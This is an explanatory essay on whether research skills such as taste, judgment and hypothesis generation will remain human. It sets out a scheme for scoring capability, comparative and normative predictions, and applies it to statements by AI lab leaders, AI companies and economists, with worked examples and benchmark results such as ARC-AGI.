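# Predictions about which research skills will remain human, and how earlier ones fared

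## The kinds of prediction and how to score them

As artificial intelligence (AI) takes over more of scientific research, many people who build or study it predict that some part of research will remain human. They usually call that part taste, judgment or creativity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a mid-2026 account of how the AI company's models speed up its work, says: "An area of human comparative advantage, for now, is research taste and judgment". Demis Hassabis, who heads the rival company Google DeepMind, also singles out taste, and some economists make a similar case for judgment.

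Philosophers, programmers and scientists have held at various times that machines could not play chess or Go with intuition, write software, prove new theorems or form scientific hypotheses. Comparing current predictions with these earlier ones takes care, because people use the same word for different skills and often confuse what machines can do with what people should keep doing.

### The steps of research and the words for them

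Most research has five steps. A researcher chooses a problem, forms a hypothesis (a new, testable explanation or conjecture), designs experiments to test it, carries them out, and interprets the results. Carrying them out may mean writing and running code, working through a proof, or handling samples in a laboratory. The order is loose, and researchers often return to the hypothesis or move to another problem after a surprising result.

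In *AI in Science*, the economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) divide the work in nearly the same way, into question generation, idea generation, design generation and testing. In their model, the rate at which new knowledge appears equals the existing stock of knowledge times the number of scientists times their productivity, and productivity is the product of four numbers, one for each stage. Because the four numbers are multiplied, a team that is very bad at picking questions achieves little even if it tests quickly, but a tenfold gain in testing alone still makes new knowledge appear ten times as fast. Machines can therefore speed up research even if there is a step they cannot do.

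Anthropic divides the work more coarsely, into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing model training, while research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing which ideas to try next. Anthropic also ranks tasks by how much they leave the worker to decide. A new employee gets an instruction, such as to fix a broken export button. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic says its AI model, Claude, already matches or beats skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment but still falls well short of them in choosing goals.

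"Taste" covers several of the five steps. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as skill at picking problems worth solving, choosing experiments worth running and drawing the right conclusions from them. It contrasts this with implementation, which it defines as writing code, debugging and running experiments. Its benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) measures only experimental taste, the part of research taste that applies once the problem is given. The model under test designs experiments and reads reports of the results, while a separate model writes all the code.

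Other writers define taste differently. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) includes the choice of what to read. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures taste as agreement with experienced researchers about which of two proposals is better, so a model with unorthodox but correct preferences would score badly. The computer scientist Julian Togelius, in *Advice for young researchers* (2026), uses the word much as an art critic might. Togelius expects doctoral programs in technical subjects to become more like art schools, where students develop their own style of asking questions and can leave the craft to AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision). It is hard to see how a benchmark could show that a machine's style was better than a person's.

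The meaning of "judgment" is also unsettled. Economists use the word for weighing what possible outcomes mean and are worth, as distinct from predicting them. The essay *AI shifts scientific excellence from output to judgement* uses it more in the sense of accountability, with researchers recording their consequential choices, the alternatives they rejected and the points at which they overrode the machine. A model could become excellent at weighing outcomes without anyone being able to hold it to account, so evidence about judgment in the economists' sense is not evidence about judgment in the essay's sense.

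"Creativity" and "imagination" usually refer to forming hypotheses. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) finds that current models fall short at this.

### Capability, comparative and normative claims

A capability claim is a statement that machines cannot do something, or will not within a stated time. An invented example is "Before 2035, no AI system will choose a research problem whose solution wins a Nobel Prize." One clear case before 2035 would refute it, and if 2035 arrives without one, the claim has come true. If the claim were that no AI system will ever do this, it could still be refuted at any time, but waiting could not confirm it. A model's failure on a test today supports a claim about that model, but only weakly supports one about its successors.

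Capability claims about research now also need to specify a standard of quality, because machines already do some work at every step. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that produces research ideas, writes code, runs experiments, analyzes the data and writes the paper. One of its papers passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine learning conference, where the acceptance rate was 70 percent. This refutes the claim that machines cannot come up with a research idea and carry it through, but it is only weak evidence against the claim that they cannot produce first-rate ideas. Togelius (November 2026) finds that an agent with a research idea typically returns a fairly solid but boring paper, the kind that used to be a respectable first publication for a doctoral student.

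A comparative claim is a statement that people are still relatively better at something, so their time is best spent on it. An example is the claim that a chemist's hour still yields more when spent choosing experiments than running them. Suppose that in an hour the chemist can either choose one good experiment or run one, while a machine can choose two or run ten. The machine is better at both. But it gives up running five experiments for each one it chooses, while the chemist gives up only one, so the pair gets most done if the chemist does the choosing. Refuting the claim would take measurements of both skills showing that the machine's lead in choosing had outgrown its lead in running. Proof that the machine chooses better than the chemist would not be enough. The arithmetic also assumes that machine time is scarce. If a laboratory can buy unlimited machine time for less than the chemist's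 pay, the chemist keeps the comparative advantage but may earn very little from it.

Anthropic words its sentence as a comparative claim, but the evidence around it is mostly about people simply being better at choosing goals, which is a matter of capability. "For now" sets no date, and Anthropic adds that research taste may be another ability that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire. With those qualifications, hardly any later AI success could count against the statement.

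A normative claim is a statement that people ought to keep doing something whether or not machines do it better: "A human committee ought to decide which diseases public money goes to, however well a model would decide." Heidari and Mohseni (2026) defend a claim of this kind in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*. They assume that AI does the central work of science better than people, with fewer errors, less bias and less effort, and argue that people should still understand the findings and direct the work. They compare the choice of research questions to an election. Even if a machine could predict the winner with certainty, its prediction would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting.

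No benchmark score can refute an argument built on that assumption. An opponent has to dispute its values, for instance by pointing to the patients who would die while people tried to understand a cure that already worked. Heidari and Mohseni reply that doctors may use a treatment before anyone can explain it, as they did with general anesthesia for more than a century, and they concede that in extreme urgency speed may come first. They value human understanding for its own sake, because a society cannot govern what it does not understand, and because people need it to catch the errors of the systems they rely on. Facts do bear on the last reason, which they accept would weigh less if researchers could verify that AI systems were reliable and pursued human ends.

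People seldom keep the three kinds of claim apart. In *Rethinking Research*, Bashir Al-Hashimi (2026), a vice president of King's College London, writes that language models "should not replace human researchers" but should instead amplify "what we do best: critical thinking, domain expertise, and imagination". The recommendation is normative, so evidence cannot test it. "What we do best" is a factual claim, and a test of imagination could show it to be wrong without refuting the recommendation. Agrawal and colleagues more carefully separate what policy ought to encourage from what AI is likely to do, and say that they mainly address the latter.

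### How models learn, and what makes a task checkable

A language model, such as Claude or the models behind ChatGPT, is a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers set those numbers by having the program predict the next fragment of text across a huge collection of writing. The model can then answer questions and write code, and with tools such as a code editor it can work as an agent.

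Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, usually comes afterwards. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program or a person scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model's numbers to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This is part of "post-training", the refinement of a model after its initial training on data. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news story about an international assessment by scientists, improvements increasingly come from post-training, and progress has been greatest in mathematics, programming, the natural sciences and autonomous operation.

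Since the method needs a score for every attempt, it suits checkable tasks, meaning those whose results a person or program can score quickly and reliably, such as a game, a proof or code with tests. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, starts from the observation that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku takes a long time to fill in and a moment to check. NOTA6 (2026), in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, a Chinese blog post about Wei's essay, lists the conditions that make checking easy:

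- the answer is objectively right or wrong
- a check takes seconds
- many attempts can go through the check at once
- the score tracks real quality closely
- the score is graded, so that it ranks one acceptable answer above another

According to the same summary, Wei's "law" is that the ease of training a model to do a task is proportional to how checkable the task is.

One test that Anthropic runs on each new model comes close to the ideal. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can, and the faster version must still pass the original tests of correctness. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. People set the goal and the measure of success in advance, so the test covers designing and running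 experiments but not choosing the problem.

Other parts of research are much harder to check. A scientist can propose a hypothesis in a minute and wait years to learn whether it is true. Baig and colleagues give the example of research on the risks of future AI systems, which often depends on forecasts about systems that do not exist yet. They note that experienced researchers frequently disagree about which proposals are good. Writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests in advance can make a hard-to-check task easy to check. Jaffe and Sherburn did something like this for experimental taste, building tasks that are easy to verify and give quick feedback. They acknowledge that their results may therefore overstate how far machines have come in research taste generally.

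### The scoring rule

Philip Su (2026), in *“Taste” Will Not Save You*, recalls that two years earlier journalists were calling "prompt engineering", the skill of wording instructions to a model, the lasting profession of the future. Models then got good enough to need less careful wording. People stopped discussing the forecast, and Su asks who admits to having been wrong. Forecasts are easy to forget or reinterpret unless someone writes down their terms.

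Scoring a prediction requires knowing who made it and when, which skill it concerned, what reason the speaker gave, how long it was meant to hold, and what would count against it. A capability claim is overturned if a machine has done what its wording ruled out, overturned in part if the wording covered several things and a machine has done some of them, and standing if no machine has yet done any of them. It is too vague to score if nobody could say what would count against it. Comparative claims depend on measurements of relative performance, as with the chemist. Normative claims get no outcome, though the factual reasons behind them may.

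A prediction is scored on its wording, even where the speaker probably meant something looser or stricter. Agrawal and colleagues, for example, assume that effective judgment "across the full range of scientific tasks" will remain hard for AI for about ten years, and they do not rule out machines acquiring it later. A machine with excellent judgment in chemistry alone would not make that assumption false, and neither would one with judgment in every field in 2041. The reason given for a prediction deserves its own entry, because a speaker may be right that machines will not do something by a certain date and wrong about what is stopping them.

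Two claims from 2026 illustrate the rule. The vague one, at the head of *AI can help with research, but humans must remain accountable* (Al-Hashimi and Jennings, 2026), is that full automation of research may be possible in narrow cases but is "neither realistic nor desirable as a general model". The precise one, that "no model spontaneously proposes null hypotheses", comes from a study in which Evans asked the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate ideas that language models had derived from their papers; 6,749 replied. A null hypothesis is the conjecture that a supposed effect does not exist, for example that a drug makes no difference.

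| | Al-Hashimi and Jennings | Evans |
|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2026 | June 2026 |
| Skill | Research as a whole | Hypothesis generation: offering null hypotheses unasked |
| Reason | People must remain accountable | Models' ideas for thousands of real papers |
| Time | None | Models current in 2026 |
| What would count against it | Unclear | A current model that offers null hypotheses without a request |
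| Outcome | Too vague to score | Standing |

Al-Hashimi and Jennings's sentence is hard to score because it makes an exception for narrow cases. A defender could call any particular success narrow, and without a date or a definition of "general model", nobody could show otherwise. "Desirable" is a value judgment and would not be scored anyway.

The word "spontaneously" makes Evans's finding easy to score. A model that offers a null hypothesis unasked counts against it, but a model that writes one on request does not. The paper's title goes further. Its claim is that current AI lacks the imagination to "diverge" as well as to "negate", but the study found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, explore a wider range of hypotheses than other models. The claim about null hypotheses is also only six months old. If a model released in 2028 offers them unasked,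 Evans will still have been right about the models of 2026, but anyone who cited the finding as proof of a permanent human skill will have been wrong.

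## AI lab leaders and AI researchers on taste

Several people building AI systems expect taste to be among the last research skills machines acquire. Few say machines will never acquire it, and their forecasts of how long people will keep the advantage range from a few years to about a decade.

### Demis Hassabis, 2024 to 2026

Hassabis has discussed the subject several times. He co-founded DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He stepped down as chief executive in August 2026, during a restructuring that followed delayed models and several prominent departures, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026).

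In October 2024, just after Hassabis learned he had won the Nobel Prize, an interviewer asked him what role such powerful tools left for the individual scientist. He answered that the systems are good at finding patterns in data but cannot figure out "what the right question is to ask", or the right hypothesis or conjecture (Nobel Prize, *Demis Hassabis*, 2024). "All of that's got to come from the human scientist," he said. He limited the forecast to "at least for the next foreseeable future".

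He was more specific about timing in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with a senior Google colleague. He said scientists should treat AI as a tool for "the next decade or so", during which "conjectures and hypotheses are going to come from the human experts". After that, AI systems might become more like collaborators. He called asking the right question the hardest part of science, harder than solving a difficult problem that someone else has posed. He thought machines still lacked the creativity for this, and asked whether one could come up with a conjecture as meaningful as the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers. But he did not think such creativity was impossible for machines in principle. He said intuition "is not magic", only knowledge that the brain has picked up through experience and cannot put into words,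 and that an AI system could eventually model it.

At the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) on 17 February 2026, the moderator asked Hassabis how a person builds scientific taste. According to the transcript, IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026), he divided taste into intuition and creativity and called it "probably the hardest thing for machines to be able to mimic". He added, "I think that is good", because taste separates great scientists from good ones. But he said "it remains to be seen" whether machines could learn it.

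This sounds less certain than the Nobel interview, but Hassabis may not have changed his mind. In 2024 he was talking mainly about existing tools, and in February 2026 about machines that might one day exist. His forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are harder to reconcile with his other statements. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, he expected AGI around 2030, give or take a year. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that he later narrowed this to two to three years. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, and he told Manyika that these include coming up with useful new hypotheses. If AGI arrives in 2030, machines will be able to form hypotheses well before "the next decade or so" is over. Both forecasts can come true only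 if people keep supplying the hypotheses after machines can do it too. The longer forecast would then be about how scientists will work, with little bearing on what machines can do.

### The 1911 test

Hassabis has proposed a test for the missing ability. Developers would train an AI system only on text written up to 1911 (1910 in the conversation with Manyika) and see whether it could come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. At IISc he said that today's systems clearly could not do this and that a system that could was still a few years away.

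*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a position paper from a Google DeepMind researcher, discusses why general relativity makes such a hard case. It distinguishes deduction, which applies a known rule to a case, as in proving a theorem from axioms; induction, which extracts a rule from many observations; and abduction, which starts from a surprising result and invents an explanation for it. Zahavy grants that large language models (LLMs) have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, and that one could plausibly do Einstein's derivations if given his assumptions. But the assumptions could not have come from patterns in data, because hardly any data suggested them. Newton's theory of gravity fitted almost everything. Experiments had confirmed one of its puzzling features, that bodies of different mass fall at the same speed, to about one part in a billion. The one known anomaly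 was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan.

According to Zahavy, Einstein got further by using thought experiments that tied abstract symbols to physical sensation. Zahavy concludes that language models are "structurally incapable" of the leap, and that to make it AI will need "world models", which simulate physical surroundings consistently.

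Zahavy's argument is weaker for abduction in general than for new axioms. Language models already work back from surprising results to their causes. Anthropic describes a routine software upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting after another, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix. This is a far smaller achievement than relativity, but it fits the definition of abduction. If Zahavy's claim is only about new axioms, it rests here on a single historical case, and most working scientists never need to produce a new axiom. The proposed remedy also implies that the obstacle lies in how present language models learn, so a machine built differently might overcome it.

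Panchekha points out that the 1911 test is difficult to run because current models were all trained on text about relativity. Panchekha also argues that scientists of the time could not have written a prompt that would have led a model to discoveries such as calculus, evolution or special relativity. The first problem can be solved, laboriously, by training a model from scratch on old text. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* describes Michael Hla's attempt, a model with 3.3 billion adjustable numbers trained on about 22 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) written before 1900. It occasionally hinted at later physics, but it also explained particles in terms of steam engines and rivers. We can't conclude much from its failures, since it was tiny by current standards and trained on far less text than a modern model. Spektrum's *Grenzen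 des maschinellen Entdeckens*, a German news report, says other researchers are studying whether models trained only on historical texts can retrace great discoveries.

A group of computer scientists and other researchers has worked out a more formal version, called the Einstein Test. A committee would choose a breakthrough without telling the system's developers in advance, and would give the system everything known before that breakthrough. The testers would describe the puzzles of the period without highlighting facts whose importance is clear only in hindsight. The system could ask for experiments, and the testers would supply any results that scientists of the time could have obtained. To pass, the system would have to produce a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

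Even a clean pass would leave part of Hassabis's claim untested, because testers who ask a model to reconcile gravity with special relativity have already chosen the problem, which he regards as the hardest part. A model with a 1911 cutoff could also read the insight from which general relativity grew, since Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable in 1907. A failure would be hard to interpret because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too, including many with excellent taste in problems.

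### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that taste was a human advantage "for now", describing taste as choosing which problems matter, which results to trust, and when to abandon an approach. One employee similarly said that people have the ideas while models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times as fast as before. Another said the human advantage was "seeing the bigger picture" beyond the task at hand.

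Anthropic calls it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce the judgment needed to choose problems. In one of its scenarios, progress stalls, perhaps because more computing power and data cannot produce what separates a great researcher from a competent one. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because, it says, every ability it can measure has kept improving along the same kind of curve. It suggests that taste may be "just another AI capability" that machines lack for a time, and gives three precedents: explaining why a joke is funny, reasoning about what other people think, and solving linguistic riddles.

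These precedents should make anyone cautious about calling a skill permanently human, but they include only skills that models later acquired and leave out any that models still fail at. The three skills are also much easier to check than taste. For example, almost anyone can tell within a minute whether an explanation of a joke is right.

Anthropic's second argument does not depend on machines acquiring taste. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make a system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at that work. If people spend their time on the small share of the work that sets direction and Claude does the rest, each person can direct far more research. The argument is most convincing for AI research, where most experiments are programs. It is less convincing for biology,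 where researchers with equally good software still have to wait for cells to grow.

In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), a post on how agents have changed its own research, OpenAI wrote that people "still set our research priorities". They also choose the results and ideas worth following up, it said, and make the decisions about scaling up, pausing or releasing a system.

Some of OpenAI's data fit this description. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produced. Among the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. But the small share of planning text is weak evidence that agents plan badly, because a plan takes fewer words than the code that carries it out, and researchers may prefer to do the planning themselves.

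OpenAI does not present the arrangement as permanent. It has set a target date for an automated AI researcher, which *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who imagines "a whole research lab in a data center". The company says that people should supervise its automated researcher, but the reasons it gives are safety and democratic control, which would still apply if a machine had better taste than its supervisors.

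### Reasons taste might come last, and replies

AI may acquire taste late, partly because the rewards for good taste are rare and slow to arrive, which leaves little data for training by reward. Suppose a scientist starts a new problem every three years and learns five years later whether it was a good choice. A forty-year career then yields about a dozen scores, each partly due to luck. Hassabis told Manyika that DeepMind looks for problems with a clear objective to maximize or minimize, and with plenty of data or a simulator that can generate more. AlphaFold had about 150,000 known protein structures to learn from. There is no comparable collection of research problems labeled by how valuable they turned out to be.

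DeepMind faced a small version of the difficulty in its early days. Hassabis recalled at Stanford that its system for playing the video game Pong lost every game 21–0 for months. Then it won a point, and before long it was winning whole games. He concluded that once a learning system has had some success, its builders can usually improve it from there. When the task is choosing research problems, that first success might take a decade.

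The reply is that much of taste consists of smaller decisions with quicker results, and that older decisions can be scored in hindsight. Anthropic did this by asking models for the next step at points where past research sessions had gone wrong, then using the rest of each session to judge the answers. In principle, one could do the same with old grant proposals. But the record shows only what happened on the path people took, so if a model suggests a different one, the judge has to guess where it would have led. The reply therefore works fairly well for choosing the next experiment on a computer, but much less well for choosing a field to spend ten years in.

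A related worry is that papers mostly describe the idea that worked, while rejected ideas are rarely written down. An experienced chemist may dismiss twenty proposals in an afternoon, each for a good reason, and write none of it down. A model trained on the resulting paper gets one example of a good choice and none of the bad ones it was chosen over, which makes it hard to learn to tell them apart.

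This is becoming less true where researchers work through AI agents, because the software can record the whole session, including the detours. Anthropic could run its comparison only because it had such records. A laboratory that trained on them would have a large collection of wrong turns and their outcomes, which no library holds. So far the records come disproportionately from AI research and programming. They also capture what researchers typed, which may leave out reasons they never put into words.

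Hassabis said at IISc that people learn taste by doing research. He credited his doctoral supervisor at University College London, Eleanor Maguire, with teaching him much of it, but said that nobody develops great taste by "just passively learning it". He thought machines would need to experiment actively, as graduate students do.

But agents now run many experiments. In an Anthropic project of April 2026, agents proposed hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety, designed every experiment and shared what they found, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. A graduate student might run a few hundred experiments in five years, and a group of agents can run that many far sooner when the experiments are programs. Whether the agents retain what they learn matters more. Hassabis lists continual learning among the things current systems are bad at, and a student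 who forgot each project after finishing it would not develop much taste either. Developers can get around this by training the next model on records of the last one's work, provided they can tell which of its choices were good, which is hard when rewards come slowly.

Govindan Rangarajan, the director of IISc, gave another reason in the same conversation with Hassabis. Companies often train models on human feedback, in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Rangarajan objected that this "tends to average things out". If three experts score two proposals out of ten, a safe one might get 6, 6 and 6, and an odd one 10, 2 and 2. The safe proposal wins on average, 6 to about 4.7, even though one expert gave the odd one full marks. A model trained on thousands of such averages will learn to write safe proposals. The solid but boring papers that Togelius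 gets from agents fit this explanation, though they could have other causes.

As a remedy, Rangarajan suggested that a single master scientist take on a model as an apprentice and correct it constantly, as a supervisor does with a doctoral student. Future AI systems might then trace their lineage to human masters, with a "Terence Tao School" named after the mathematician. This would take a great deal of the master's time, and the apprentice would inherit the master's blind spots along with the taste. Another way to avoid averaging is to train on results instead of opinions. AlphaGo, DeepMind's system for the board game Go, learned partly from winning and losing, and it found strategies that professional players had missed for centuries. Hassabis was delighted by this but told the Stanford audience that there were "more levels of creativity". Research also seldom has as clear an outcome as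 a game, so training on results works only where someone has found a good way to score them.

The lack of quick and reliable rewards seems the most serious of the four reasons, because it also limits the replies to the other three. More records, more experiments and better teachers all help a model learn, but somebody still has to know which choices were good. If so, models should develop taste earlier in areas where the results of a choice are clear within days than in areas where they take years.

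### Interests and scores

Everyone quoted here has something to gain from being believed, though their incentives don't all favor the same prediction. Companies that sell research tools benefit when scientists see the tools as helpers rather than replacements. In a post about how customers spend more as they find more value, OpenAI (2026) repeated the statement that people still set priorities. But these companies also benefit when investors expect the tools to do everything soon. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that raising money might be one motive for some of the industry's messaging. Researchers have a more personal stake, since taste is the skill the best of them pride themselves on.

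Su, who writes mainly about software products, sees the same thing in product managers who say the future is all about taste. Su thinks some people use the word to mean whatever current AI cannot do, so its meaning changes as AI improves, while others use it for a quality they assume only humans can have. This criticism does not apply to Hassabis, who named his test before any system could pass it, or to Anthropic, whose list of choices is specific enough to measure. Su also argues that a few people may have exceptional taste, but most of those who count on theirs to protect them do not, and a model could surpass them long before it surpassed the best.

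Under the scoring rule, the statements come out as follows.

| Statement | Source | Kind of claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cannot find the right question, hypothesis or conjecture (October 2024) | Nobel Prize | Capability | Overturned in part |
| Language models cannot make the leap to new axioms (January 2026) | Zahavy | Capability | Standing |
| Hypotheses will come from human experts for the next decade or so (early 2026) | Hassabis and Manyika | Unclear: ability or working practice | Too vague to score |
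| Taste is probably the hardest thing for machines to mimic (February 2026) | IISc | Capability | Too vague to score |
| Today's systems could not derive general relativity from the knowledge of 1911 (February 2026) | IISc | Capability | Standing |
| Taste is a human advantage for now (June 2026) | Anthropic | Comparative | Depends on measurements |
| People still set research priorities (September 2026) | OpenAI | Description of current practice | None |

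The October 2024 statement covered several things, and only part of it has been overturned. Within months, an AI system given only introductory information proposed a microbiology hypothesis that matched human researchers' unpublished findings. A machine had thus found the right hypothesis well within the foreseeable future. But the researchers had supplied the question, so the case does not test the part of the claim that Hassabis considers most important.

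## Economists on judgment

Lab leaders mostly argue from what is hard for machines to learn, while economists who make a similar forecast about judgment start from prices. When something becomes cheaper, people want more of its complements (the things they use with it) and less of its substitutes (the things it replaces). For example, when cheap computer chips made it possible to do photography with arithmetic, digital camera parts became more valuable and film chemicals less so.

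In *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb of the University of Toronto described AI as a technology for making predictions. They argued that as prediction gets cheaper, human prediction skills lose value because machines can replace them, while judgment gains value because somebody still has to decide what the predicted outcomes are worth. For example, a machine might predict what each of two treatments would do to a patient, but the doctor and patient would still have to weigh the side effects, given the patient's age, lifestyle and family situation.

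### A decision with a free forecast

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb turned the argument into a mathematical model in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019). Suppose a hypothetical laboratory can either improve its existing battery, which is certain to earn 6 million dollars, or develop a new material. The new material is equally likely to produce a light but short-lived battery or a heavy but durable one. Nobody has worked out yet whether buyers want either kind. Each kind is equally likely to earn 10 million dollars or nothing, independently of the other.

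With no further information, the new material would earn 5 million on average, so the laboratory keeps the old battery and earns 6 million. If a machine predicts, perfectly and for free, which kind of battery the material will make, the forecast alone doesn't help. Even if the laboratory knows the battery will be light, it still expects 5 million and keeps the old one. But if someone also works out what a light battery would earn, the laboratory can develop the material when the figure is 10 million and keep the old battery when it is zero, earning 8 million on average.

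Without the forecast, someone would have to work out the earnings of both kinds. The laboratory would take the risk only if both were worth 10 million, which happens a quarter of the time. The laboratory would average 7 million.

| Average earnings, in millions | No forecast | Free forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody works out the payoffs | 6 | 6 |
| Someone works out the payoffs | 7 | 8 |

Judgment therefore adds 1 million without the forecast and 2 million with it. The forecast also saves effort because only one kind of battery needs evaluating.

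The table leaves out the time that judgment takes, which the full model includes. If people judge slowly, better forecasts make improvements in their judgment more valuable. If they already judge quickly enough to evaluate both outcomes, prediction and judgment are substitutes. Better forecasts then make further improvements in judgment less valuable, because people need to do only half as much evaluating.

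The value of judgment also depends on what people are judging. In slides on the Technology Policy Institute (2017) website, Gans distinguishes hidden costs from hidden opportunities. With good predictions, people take more risks by default, so spotting a hidden cost that should stop them becomes more valuable. Spotting a hidden opportunity becomes less valuable, because people need fewer reasons to depart from the safe choice. This complicates applying the argument to research taste, since much of what people admire in great scientists is their ability to see opportunities that others miss.

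*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, a July 2025 working paper by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, is more encouraging. In its model, recognizing opportunities to start or improve something always complements the machine. But its machine replaces skill at carrying out tasks, whereas the machine in the slides makes predictions. Current AI agents do both, so it isn't obvious which result applies to a scientist who works with them.

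### Who supplies the judgment

The battery example shows that judgment can become more valuable, but not that people will supply it. In a footnote to the 2019 chapter, Agrawal and colleagues wrote, "we assume that only humans can do judgment". They thought this reasonable because, beyond some rudimentary experiments, an AI had no way to work out what people value.

The 2016 post explained that self-driving cars work by predicting what a human driver would do. A reader had already objected to the post, asking why a machine could not likewise predict what people would conclude about an ethical question and adopt their answer. Agrawal and Goldfarb had conceded in the post that some judgment tasks would become "a series of predictions".

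Training on human feedback, which Rangarajan criticized for averaging out opinions, already does something like this by teaching the model which answers people prefer. In the battery example, a model with enough sales data might predict the earnings of a light battery as well as it predicts the weight. That would leave people to decide whose interests the laboratory should serve, and the case for reserving that decision for them is mainly normative.

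According to the published summary of an interview (Euchner and Agrawal, 2025, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*), Agrawal holds that only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs. *AI in Science*, which he wrote with McHale and Oettl and released about six months later, leaves open the possibility that AI could do this too.

### *AI in Science*

In *AI in Science*, Agrawal and colleagues define judgment as the ability to "discern and evaluate the practical and normative significance" of how things are or could be. Their definition includes sensitivity to context, weighing conflicting aims, understanding how people would feel about an outcome, guessing at causes and making analogies. This is much broader than working out payoffs, and it covers most of what other writers call creativity. The breadth also makes the forecast that judgment will remain human less likely to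 be proved wrong, because a machine that set payoffs perfectly but made poor analogies would still lack judgment in this sense.

They give judgment some role in each of their four stages of research. In question generation, machines can find patterns that people then have to interpret. For example, the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan studied how judges decide whether to detain defendants before trial. They had an algorithm alter mug shots so that the defendants looked more likely to be released, then asked people what had changed. The two answers that stood out were that the defendants looked better groomed and fuller in the face. A researcher would be unlikely to notice the second pattern unaided.

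In the model, scientists generate new ideas by combining old ones. Twenty existing ideas can form 1,048,575 combinations, and forty can form more than a trillion. Scientists cannot examine them all, so they need judgment to pick out a promising few and then to recognize one good enough to pursue.

Machines are most useful in design generation, such as proposing molecules that might bind to a protein. If each proposal has a 1 in 50 chance of working, a team can expect to run 50 tests to find one that works. A model whose proposals work 1 time in 10 cuts that to 10. The formula for this stage does not include judgment, although scientists may still have to weigh a drug's effectiveness against its safety. In testing, they also have to decide how plausible a hypothesis was before the evidence came in.

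None of this establishes that machines will lack judgment. In their abstract, Agrawal and colleagues treat human judgment as "indispensable" for some tasks, but they only assume, in a footnote, that it will stay hard for AI for ten years. They offer no measurement to support that figure.

Agrawal and colleagues give reasons for thinking judgment is hard. One comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher who argued that people know more than they can tell. A chemist may sense that a reaction will fail without being able to say why. This tacit knowledge helps explain why early AI disappointed, since programmers could not write down rules that experts could not put into words. But Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that tacit knowledge may not stop a system that learns from examples, and Hassabis makes much the same point when he says intuition is not magic.

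Polanyi also thought that discovery requires a personal obsession with a problem. That may well be true of great scientists, but a machine might not need an obsession to find the same answer. Another argument is based on Einstein's 1945 report that he seemed to think in images and other signs, not words. Even if he described his own mind accurately, a language model might reach the same ideas differently, as Agrawal and colleagues recognize.

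### The ARC puzzles

The evidence is better on abduction, the step from a surprising fact to a possible explanation, which Zahavy also discusses. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025) suggest in *Abduction, Judgment, and Algorithms* that "research judgment" consists of abduction and the judgment used in choosing questions. They call the ARC puzzles an "archetypal test of abductive inference".

François Chollet, an AI researcher, devised these puzzles. Each one shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver guesses the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. People usually find this easy. In September 2025, Agrawal and colleagues wrote that traditional language models did badly, though reasoning models had improved substantially.

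*AI in Science* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 9 percent on ARC-AGI in early 2024 and that OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5 percent by the end of the year. Scores fell to the low single digits in 2025 on a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, but by January 2026 the best system had reached 54.2 percent, compared with 60 percent for an individual person. Agrawal and colleagues expected the gap to narrow further but believed that "a gap will persist", at least in the wide range of areas where human judgment excels.

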